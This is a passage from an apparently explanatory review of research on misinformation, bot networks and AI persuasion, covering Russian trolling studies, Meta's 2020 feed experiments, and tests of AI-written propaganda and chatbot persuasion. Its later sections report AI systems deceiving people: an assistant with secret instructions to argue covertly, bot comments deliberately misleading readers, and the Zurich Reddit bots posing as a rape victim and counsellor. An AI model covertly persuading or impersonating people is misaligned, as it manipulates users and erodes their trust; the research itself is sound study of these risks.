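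The estimates for voting are more precise. Compared with no exposure, the observed exposure was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin and say that the predicted change was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations. But the upper end of the 90% interval is just above the Wisconsin margin.

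That comparison needs two corrections. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so 0.78 points of switching would move the margin by 1.56 points. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the posts affected nobody else, the margin in the whole electorate would have moved by at most about 0.21 × 1.56 = 0.33 points, less than half of Trump's lead in Wisconsin. The conclusion seems to hold for Twitter if the study's estimate is unbiased.

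### Why these nulls are weaker than they look

Eady and colleagues had no record of which posts participants saw, so they counted the posts that could have appeared in each participant's timeline. If half of the people counted as exposed never saw a Russian post, and seeing one moved opinion by 0.1 standard deviations, the measured difference would be 0.05.

The concentration of exposure among committed partisans is a harder problem. Someone who already ranked Trump above Clinton in April 2016 couldn't move any further towards Trump on that question. In the 2017 survey, too, people who mostly followed politicians and commentators from their own side were the most likely to have interacted with Russian accounts. Both teams suggest this is one reason the campaign failed, and it probably is. It also means that their data contain very little evidence of how the same posts would affect undecided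 voters. A campaign that reached a different audience could have a different effect.

*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* objects that selection can bias the 2017 survey's estimate. It also mentions a working paper that found changes in how often people tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's automated accounts had contacted them. The working paper describes this finding as correlational.

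The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that some commentators took the 2023 study as proof that the whole story of Russian interference had been a fantasy, while the *Esquire* writer Jack Holmes compared studying Twitter to studying "a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River". Holmes has a point about audience size. The agency published far more posts on Twitter in 2016, some 57,000 compared with 2,400 on Facebook, but Facebook had about 3.5 times as many American users. Facebook estimated that 126 million people could have seen the agency's content over two years, and no equivalent survey covers those people.

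Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, since talk of Russian interference made people doubt that elections were legitimate. Their surveys could not test this.

The more recent *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) covers other platforms, but measures general use rather than exposure to one campaign. It uses two large panels, one on the 2020 election and one on the COVID-19 pandemic, each with tracking data on participants' online activity. The statistical method separates differences between people from changes within the same person, so that heavy users' lasting traits are not mistaken for effects of use. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. However,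 time on a platform is a crude measure of exposure to falsehoods, because most of what people see there is neither false nor political.

### Removing untrustworthy sources from the feed

Random assignment solves the selection problem, and Meta's collaboration with academics during the 2020 US election made it possible on real feeds. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) first measured how much people saw from pages, groups, accounts and websites that repeatedly published misinformation. They classed a source as untrustworthy once Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it publishing misinformation twice.

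Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, and 0.1% on Instagram, according to Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the Australian university UTS. About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23%, received nearly 80% of all views of these sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

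The team then recruited nearly 16,000 volunteers and, for about three months around the election, removed most posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of a random half. Exposure in the feed fell by about 70%. The researchers had registered in advance the ten measures they would compare for each platform, among them trust in the media, polarisation, whether people believed false claims and how well they distinguished these from true ones. None changed measurably, even among people who had seen a lot of untrustworthy content beforehand, although the estimates for that group were less precise.

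This study is the strongest direct test so far of whether a platform can change beliefs by removing known sources of misinformation. It selected sources because they had published falsehoods, regardless of whether they were automated, so it doesn't test the effect of bots specifically. It is still relevant because people who use bot networks to repeatedly promote false stories hope to affect the same outcomes it measured.

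### How many people it takes to detect one point

Suppose that 30% of users believe a false claim, and that exposure to it raises the figure to 31%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Here the answer is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2139) / 0.01², or about 33,000 people in each group.

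Experimenters can manage with fewer if they ask the same question beforehand, because they can then subtract much of the variation that existed already. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the required number falls by the square of that correlation, 0.49, and so roughly halves:

| Change from 30% | People per group, no adjustment | With a prior answer (correlation 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
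| 5 points | 1,400 | 700 |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 4,300 |
| 1 point | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 0.5 points | 132,000 | 68,000 |

With at most 8,000 people in each group, the experiment on untrustworthy sources could reliably detect a change of about 2 percentage points in a single belief, or perhaps 1.5 with adjustment. Scales that combine many questions are more precise than a single yes-or-no answer, so the experiment may have been more sensitive for some outcomes. But it could easily have missed a one-point change, which would amount to 2.3 million people across Facebook's 231 million adult American accounts.

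An effect limited to heavy consumers is even harder to detect. If removing untrustworthy sources lowered belief by 4 points among the most exposed 2.5% and did nothing for anyone else, the average change would be 0.1 points, and detecting it would take more than 3 million people per group. A study of heavy consumers alone would need only about 2,100 people per group. But if the experiment's volunteers resembled Facebook users in general, only about 200 people in each half belonged to the top 2.5%, too few to detect a change much smaller than 13 points.

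### What the experiment left in place

Rizoiu calls the research good science but lists several reasons not to read it as clearing the platforms. The most important is how it defined untrustworthy sources. Meta's partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software then matched their verdicts to other posts, about 180 million pieces of content over the year, but a source that had been checked fewer than two times counted as trustworthy. The low exposure figures therefore cover only repeat offenders that the system had caught. Deceptive networks that rotate their accounts would tend to stay below the threshold.

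The treatment was also small. On an average day, a Facebook user in the experiment lost about three posts out of 250, or roughly 270 over three months, and an Instagram user lost about 12 out of 1,050. These are averages, so heavy consumers must have lost many more.

The comparison group did not have a normal feed. From early November 2020, Meta used 63 emergency measures to reduce the falsehoods shown to everyone, and one reanalysis of a related experiment estimated that they cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. If an ordinary feed would have contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the comparison group saw 76 and the treated group, with 70% fewer, saw about 23. In this example, the experiment measured the effect of removing about 53 posts, while cleaning a normal feed to the same level would have removed about 77.

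Participants had to volunteer, and people who agree to let researchers alter their feeds may differ from those who refuse. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees. As in the project's study of deceptive networks, the academics controlled the text but relied on Meta's systems for every measurement, which the project's independent evaluator called "independence by permission". Tech Policy Press' *The politics of social media research* argues that Meta's leaked internal documents are better evidence about the company's role in politics than its joint studies with academics. Those documents may well be better evidence of what managers knew, but they are a poor substitute for a randomised comparison for testing whether posts changed beliefs.

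Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues limit their claim to immediate effects. They note that their intervention "is no longer possible" in the United States because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025, and they warn that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably as a result. Their exposure figures are from 2020, so they are of little use for estimating exposure in 2026.

### Other changes to real feeds

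Several other experiments from the 2020 project fit the same pattern. One removed reshared posts from the feeds of Facebook volunteers, which is closely relevant to deceptive networks such as Rally Forge that depended on strangers' reshares. The main result, given in the title of the 2023 paper listed in Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, is that reshares amplify political news but "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

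*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* describes a much stronger treatment. Researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote and the rest to do so for one week. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge, but secondary analyses suggest that it made people less informed about general news and possibly less likely to believe misinformation circulating online. Both can be true, because someone who leaves Facebook stops seeing its news as well as its rumours. The researchers also saw a possible fall in votes for Trump, but it did not pass the significance threshold they had set in advance.

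Political advertising offers another comparison because advertisers, unlike most bot operators, can pay to reach the people they want. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, views of the candidates or belief in the election's legitimacy, overall or within either party. Most of the presidential advertisements went to the parties' own supporters, often to raise money, so they too mainly reached people who had already decided.

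Two newer experiments on X found effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder participants' feeds during the 2024 US campaign, which did not require X's permission. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved them up for some people and down for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about 2 points colder. The study measured feelings rather than factual beliefs, and the posts were not necessarily false, but the result shows that changing a real feed can shift attitudes within days.

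In the other experiment, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some questions, including the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranking was turned off.

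This asymmetry matters for all of Meta's 2020 experiments, which took something away from people who had used Facebook or Instagram for years, then looked for a change within weeks. If years of exposure had already formed someone's beliefs, removing the posts would not necessarily undo them, and the experiment could find no effect. Removal studies are a good guide to what a platform could achieve by cleaning up its feed today, but a much poorer guide to how the feed originally affected people.

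Experiments on individual users cannot detect how a feed changes the supply of posts that everyone sees. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that when ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. If politicians learn from a feed that outrage spreads, they will post more of it, and users in both halves of an experiment will see those posts. The difference between the halves would be zero even if the feed had changed the whole debate. Measuring this effect would require randomising whole communities or countries, or following what people post over years.

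Researchers seldom get the access to large platforms that they need to test such ideas. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, propose using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds, apps and moderation services and so change what consenting users see. An independent team could repeat the experiment of removing untrustworthy sources there, using its own list. But Bluesky has fewer users than Facebook, and they differ from Facebook's, so an effect found there might not hold elsewhere. The power calculation also applies to independent teams.

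### Multiplying views by persuasion

Researchers can also measure small effects by estimating persuasion in a survey, where large samples are cheap, and combining the estimate with the platform's viewing records. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, did this for 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of the American vaccine rollout. In experiments with 18,725 people in total, they tested whether headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on plausibility, political slant and other qualities. The one quality that reliably predicted a loss of intention was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine could harm a person's health.

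The researchers then used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the persuasive effect of all 13,206 links, and multiplied each prediction by the link's audience. For example, a false headline that lowers intentions by 1 point among its viewers and reaches a million people would change 10,000 people's intentions. An accurate but misleading headline that lowers them by only 0.2 points but reaches 50 million would change 100,000.

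The real figures were more lopsided. The links had 2.7 billion views, and those that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 0.3% of them, according to MIT Sloan (2024), where two of the researchers worked. Flagged stories reduced vaccination intentions more per view, but unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced them about 46 times as much in total. The most-viewed link was a mainstream newspaper story about a doctor who had died two weeks after vaccination. Its headline implied a connection that the article treated as uncertain. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links put together.

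Vaccine-sceptical content lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.3 percentage points per Facebook user, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. The estimated loss from flagged stories was 46 times smaller, at about 0.05 points. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers calculated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the sceptical content.

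The total of 3 million is less certain than the ratio. Survey participants read a headline with some care and answer at once, while a Facebook user scrolls past it and may have forgotten it a week later. The method also adds up the effects of many headlines on the same person, although the tenth alarming story probably has less effect than the first. Many people would have heard about the doctor's death from television anyway. Each of these errors makes the total too high, but each also inflates the estimate for flagged stories, so they partly cancel out in the ratio. They don't cancel completely if repeated stories have less effect, because people saw the unflagged ones much more often. Even if that halved the ratio, unflagged stories would still have had about 23 times the effect of flagged ones.

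This approach would suit a study of bots or deceptive networks. A researcher with a platform's viewing records could draw a random sample of a network's posts, weighted by views, and test them on survey participants who had never seen them. This would measure the persuasive effect of the average view, which the researcher could multiply by the number of people who would not otherwise have seen the claim. Researchers could have run the survey part of such a study with the Russian posts that Twitter released, without spreading propaganda in a real feed. Bail and colleagues rejected an experiment with troll-style messages on a live platform as highly unethical. A survey raises fewer objections if participants consent and learn afterwards which claims were false.

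### The dispute over harm

Scholars disagree about what these small and null effects mean. In 2024 Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the behavioural research in *Nature* and rejected three popular beliefs about false and inflammatory content online: that the average user sees a lot of it, that algorithms are mainly to blame, and that social media is a leading cause of wider problems such as polarisation. They argue that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe who are strongly motivated to look for such content. They want platforms held accountable mainly for exposure in that fringe, where they think harm is most likely.

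In a commentary in the same journal, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than such accounts suggest. They pointed to false beliefs that remain widespread despite evidence against them that is beyond reasonable doubt, such as the belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, and argued that efforts to counter them are urgent.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A belief can be false, widespread and dangerous without social media posts by obscure sources having caused it, because politicians and television also spread it. Evidence of how many people believe in election fraud therefore doesn't refute a review about online exposure, nor does low exposure on Facebook refute a commentary about misinformation in general.

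Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The vaccine data support Budak and colleagues if misinformation means only claims that fact-checkers have flagged, since those claims had few views and little total effect. If it also includes true stories with misleading headlines, the same data show an effect on millions of people, mostly from established news organisations. The second definition is more useful for measuring harm, but it makes bots and fake accounts look less important, because most of the harm comes from content that reached people without them.

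The two sides can also emphasise different parts of the same distribution. The most exposed 2.5% of Facebook accounts are a narrow fringe, but they number about 5.8 million. It is not settled whether these users sought the content out. The Russian posts of 2016 reached people mostly through retweets by ordinary accounts, so many recipients had not looked for them, although they had chosen to follow people who would share such posts.

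The remaining disagreement is partly about who has the burden of proof. A sceptic can reasonably say that several large experiments found no effect on beliefs. Someone who is worried can reply that half a percentage point of Facebook's American adults is more than a million people. Distinguishing an effect of that size on a single belief from zero takes 68,000 people per group, even when participants are also asked about the belief beforehand, and none of the Meta experiments described here had that many.

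## Testing AI-written messages and fake consensus on people

Survey experiments on AI persuasion find effects large enough to detect with a few thousand people, while the platform experiments would have needed tens of thousands more, mainly because survey researchers decide what participants look at. How well a survey result applies to social media depends partly on what the participants did. Some read one AI-written message, some argued with a chatbot for several minutes, and some looked at a comment section in which several accounts agreed with one another. News reports tend to call all of this AI persuasion, but a bot network can get a passing reader to see a post far more easily than to hold a conversation.

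### Reading one message

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, ran an early test with GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. They took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had linked to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each participant gave an opinion on four of the topics without reading anything, and on the other two after reading an article, so every topic had a comparison group.

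Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended claim. Excluding them raised agreement to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for the original propaganda.

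The researchers also calculated that an operator who wrote better prompts and used the best of three articles on each topic could reach 52.7%. This is probably too high, because they chose the articles that scored best in the same survey, and some of those will have scored well by luck. Testing the chosen articles on new participants would give a fairer estimate.

An increase of 19 points is very large for political persuasion, but most participants had probably never thought about Saudi Arabia and the wall. Someone who knows only that the Saudis reportedly promised the money has some reason to agree. The survey did not question participants again a week later or after they had heard a rebuttal. The comparison between AI and human propaganda is more informative. The gap was small, and newer models have presumably closed it. AI may help propagandists more by increasing their output than by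 making it more persuasive. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed disinformation site before and after it adopted AI, found that the tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

### What an "AI-generated" label changes

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a message persuades people less when they are told that AI wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a GPT-4o message about one of four policies on which few people hold firm views, such as paying college athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author.

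In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) reports that about 92% of those who saw a label believed it. Support for the policy moved by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The shift with the AI label was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label and 0.11 points larger than with no label, but neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

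The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so the AI label could have removed at most about 18% of the shift. The 9.74-point shift is less certain, because no group answered the questions twice without reading a message. Older participants were an exception to the main result. Their shift was about three points smaller under the AI label than under the human label.

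The label in this experiment described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than a label a platform would use. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the messages. Learning who wrote an argument for paying athletes doesn't change how good the argument is, but a realistic picture of an explosion is evidence only if it is a photograph. Labeling a fabricated picture could therefore matter much more than these results suggest.

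*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. This need not contradict Gallegos and colleagues, since someone can call an argument weak and still move towards its position. If a label makes users react less, as some research on TikTok suggests, the ranking algorithm will also show the post to fewer people, even if those who read it are just as persuaded.

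### Talking with a chatbot

Conversation changes people's opinions more than a single message does. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They instructed the models to persuade participants to adopt a given position. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and the researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

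A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved them 3.6 points more than that. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

The most effective of eight instructions, to provide facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

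More claims also meant more false ones. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But the false claims seem to have accompanied the persuasion rather than caused it. When the researchers told another model, Llama, to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Counting false claims in these conversations therefore wouldn't show what persuaded people.

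A bot operator wouldn't need the largest models to persuade people. The researchers had a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, generate at least 12 candidate replies, and trained a second model to predict which one would change a person's mind most. With its replies picked this way, the small model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Newer studies compare chatbots with human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of their two surveys, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The median chatbot wrote 614 words, several times as many as a speaker could fit into such a video, so some of the advantage may come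 from giving people more to read. Telling GPT-4.1 to use facts made it less persuasive (12.7 points, against 17.1 without the instruction), so that instruction doesn't make every model more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a harder test, in which AI competed against 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Typed conversation suits AI because a model can produce a page of specific claims in seconds.

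### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers in all of these studies made sure that participants received the persuasive message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that could try to persuade people only when an opportunity arose. They built an AI assistant, recruited registered voters from three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

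One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week but did not tell them what to discuss.

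Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that just touches zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one survey question, covert argument produced a change of 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation a change of 21 points.

The researchers chose basic income because it connects to jobs and money, which people do ask chatbots about. Even so, the covert assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had never encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and by the end 60% had encountered it. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations.

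Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The assignment raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on people who heard it because of the assignment is 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers' other comparisons give some idea of what accounts for the rest:

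| What participants experienced | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Covert argument, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Covert argument, people who heard it because of the assignment | 0.068 |
| The same, with an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Paid task of discussing social media with a slanted assistant | 0.17 |
| One open argument about basic income | 0.36 |

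The effect seems to fade within days (third row), although people who happened to raise the economy just before the survey are not a random group. The fourth row comes from a separate test on a different topic earlier in the study, and that effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later. The covert argument was also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open argument.

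Even in this restrained campaign, users of the covert assistant were more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

Unlike an AI assistant, a social media bot can raise any subject unprompted, but users haven't asked for its help and can scroll past its posts.

### From a survey to a feed

The difference between forced and voluntary attention also applies to posts. A 200-word post might move its readers by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Reading it takes most of a minute, but Facebook counts a view after a quarter of a second. If one viewer in 20 reads the post and the rest take in nothing, the average effect per viewer is 0.3 points. If two-fifths of that effect lasts a month, as happened after the GPT-4o conversations, 0.12 points remain.

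With a standard deviation of 30 points, a platform experiment would need about a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a change. So the large effects in surveys and the null results from real feeds can both be correct. The one-in-20 figure and the rate of forgetting don't come from data on posts, so anyone forecasting the effect of a real campaign would have to measure both.

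Surveys also inflate the effect of reading a message. Researchers usually ask for participants' opinions immediately afterwards, before they can forget the argument or hear a rebuttal. Participants can often guess what is being tested. Researchers also tend to choose subjects on which people have no firm opinion, where a message can show an effect. In a feed, by contrast, many readers of a political post already agree with it.

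Where participants are recruited may also affect the results. Velez and colleagues tested their two models on people from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. One open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, compared with 0.36 among the voters in their main study. The set-ups were not identical, but a difference between these groups would matter because many experiments on AI persuasion rely on Prolific.

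Surveys can also understate a message's effect. A survey normally shows a message once, from a stranger, whereas users may see the same claim many times in a feed, sometimes from friends.

### Several accounts that agree

A network of bots can also make a view look popular. *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences* (Lu, Lim and Yin, 2025) tested this with 176 Americans, who judged whether political news stories were real or fake and could read comments below each one. The control group saw three comments by earlier human participants. A second group saw the same three plus three more by GPT-4o bots, which always called real stories fake and fake stories real. For a third group, the bots replied to the human comments instead.

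Bot comments and bot replies both made people worse at judging the news, by about a quarter of a standard deviation per judgement. With accuracy around 60%, the standard deviation is about 49 percentage points, so accuracy fell by roughly 12 points. The loss was mainly on stories that conflicted with the participant's politics. Both also made people less willing to share real news, bot comments more than bot replies. Neither changed people's willingness to share fake news.

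Three short comments did a lot of harm here, but the conditions favoured the bots. The researchers picked stories that people found hard to judge, told participants to review the comments carefully, and paid them for correct answers, so participants had good reason to treat the comments as clues. The experiment also had no group that saw three additional misleading comments by humans. It shows that unanimous wrong comments mislead people, and that GPT-4o can write them, but not that they work better because an AI wrote them. A person writing the comments by hand from three fake accounts might do as well on a single story.

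How the effect changes with the number of bots is a separate question. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of AI agents in a group from 0 to 75%. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the members at random, and both described the same abstract shape. Each then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of the descriptions in the final round:

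| Share of AI agents | Consensus |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents helped people to agree, mostly on the people's own wording. When agents made up a third or half of the group, members agreed less because neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75%, the group agreed again, but on the agents' wording. Groups with 12.5% agents settled on descriptions with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while those with 75% used "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The agents' wording was similar from the start because they ran on the same model, and they changed it less than people did. People at first resisted expressions that they thought came from an AI, but adopted them as they became the group's norm.

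These percentages are not reliable thresholds for how many bots it takes to capture a discussion. Judging by the test statistics, each condition had only 24 participants, agents included. A group's consensus depends on early accidents, such as who first says "rabbit", so another 24 participants might have produced a different curve. The task also differs from a dispute over facts, because people have no prior opinion about an abstract shape and no description of it is false. When the researchers used a weaker model at the 33.3% level, consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.73, so any threshold depends on the model too.

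*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes a design that addresses belief more directly. Its 25 participants, arranged in a five-by-five grid, can be people, AI models or a mixture. They answer whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, then see their neighbours' statements and revise their own over several rounds, without knowing which neighbours are human.

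### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran a field experiment in which covert accounts posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view, which gave the team a public record of persuasion.

The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions, which the software assigned to posts at random. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's past posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts for each post, and an AI judge chose one. The three versions earned deltas on 17%, 18% and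 9% of posts respectively, compared with about 3% for human comments.

The team assigned the three versions at random, so the comparisons among them are fairly trustworthy. The results match Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personal information adds little. The comparison with humans, which made the headlines, is much weaker because it was not randomised. The 3% figure for humans covers every direct reply, including careless ones, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts.

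The rate per comment is also a poor measure of how many people changed their minds. Suppose a post attracts 30 human replies and its author awards one delta. The rate is 3.3% per comment, even though the author was persuaded. If an AI comment wins that delta instead, the AI's rate rises but the number of changed minds stays the same. To find out whether the bots changed any additional minds, the team would have had to leave some randomly chosen posts without an AI comment and compare the share of authors in each group who awarded a delta to anyone.

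The team also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts it commented on because they were later deleted, leaving 478. If the deleted posts had earned no deltas and were spread evenly across the three versions, the 17% would fall to under 8%. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, also just under 8%, although that count presumably includes follow-up replies in the same threads. The human baseline might fall too if it included deleted posts, so the size of the AI's advantage is unclear.

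The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and that no user had consented. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, arguing that the project yielded important insights at minimal risk. Reddit later let the moderators release the comments.

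Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the 1,532 released comments. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 65% appealed to personal experience that the writer could not have had. Three-quarters cited outside sources. Disagreement appeared in 93%, which is less remarkable because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post.

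The archive is good evidence of which tactics the models used, but it can't show which ones worked, because nobody randomised them. Matching every comment to its deltas would still mean comparing different posts, and the AI judge may have favoured comments with invented experience on posts whose writers were easier to persuade. The archive also doesn't record which model or version wrote each comment. Jaidka and Ahmed compare the comments with studies of human writers on the forum, rather than with human replies in the same threads.

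The experiment is also poor evidence about fake consensus, although the Zurich team suggested that it hints at how effective AI-powered botnets could be. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so nearly every thread's author encountered only one AI account, usually alongside human ones. The users had also come to the forum to hear arguments against their views, unlike most people in a comment section.

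### Seeing bots that aren't there

Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, said on the social network Bluesky that the Reddit experiment had damaged the forum because its members might stop trusting that they were talking to people. Bots and news about them can reduce this trust even if the bots persuade no one.

People believe that bots are very common. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), participants estimated on average that 31.9% of social media accounts were bots. Twitter's figure for spam or false accounts was 5%, Varol's team had estimated 9 to 15% for automated accounts, and even Elon Musk, who had a commercial interest in a high number, had said 20%.

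Some of this overestimation may come from confusing accounts with posts. If bots post more than people do, as the flagged accounts in Shao and colleagues' study did, users who judge by the posts they see will overestimate the share of accounts that are bots, even if they recognise every bot.

Participants then looked at 20 profiles and tried to tell the bots from the people, without learning whether they were right. Afterwards, their average estimate rose to 37.8%. They became less confident that they could spot a bot, and the share who wanted the strictest regulation rose from 27.1% to 38.6%. Both before and after the task, they thought that bots influenced other people considerably more than themselves. The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing profiles, so some of the change may come from being asked again. People might also reasonably raise their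 estimate after seeing a page full of suspicious profiles.

Yan and colleagues note that people may dismiss accounts with opposing political views by calling them bots. The rumour that the Yandex strikes had silenced Russia's bots gave people a reason to do the same. In *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), the Ukrainian news site Texty quotes the researcher Renée DiResta, who says the story appeals to people because it supports a comforting belief that their political opponents aren't real.

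People can also come to distrust true posts. Altay and Gilardi, cited by Gallegos and colleagues, found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed AI had written them entirely. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the bots affected sharing only by making people less likely to share real news.

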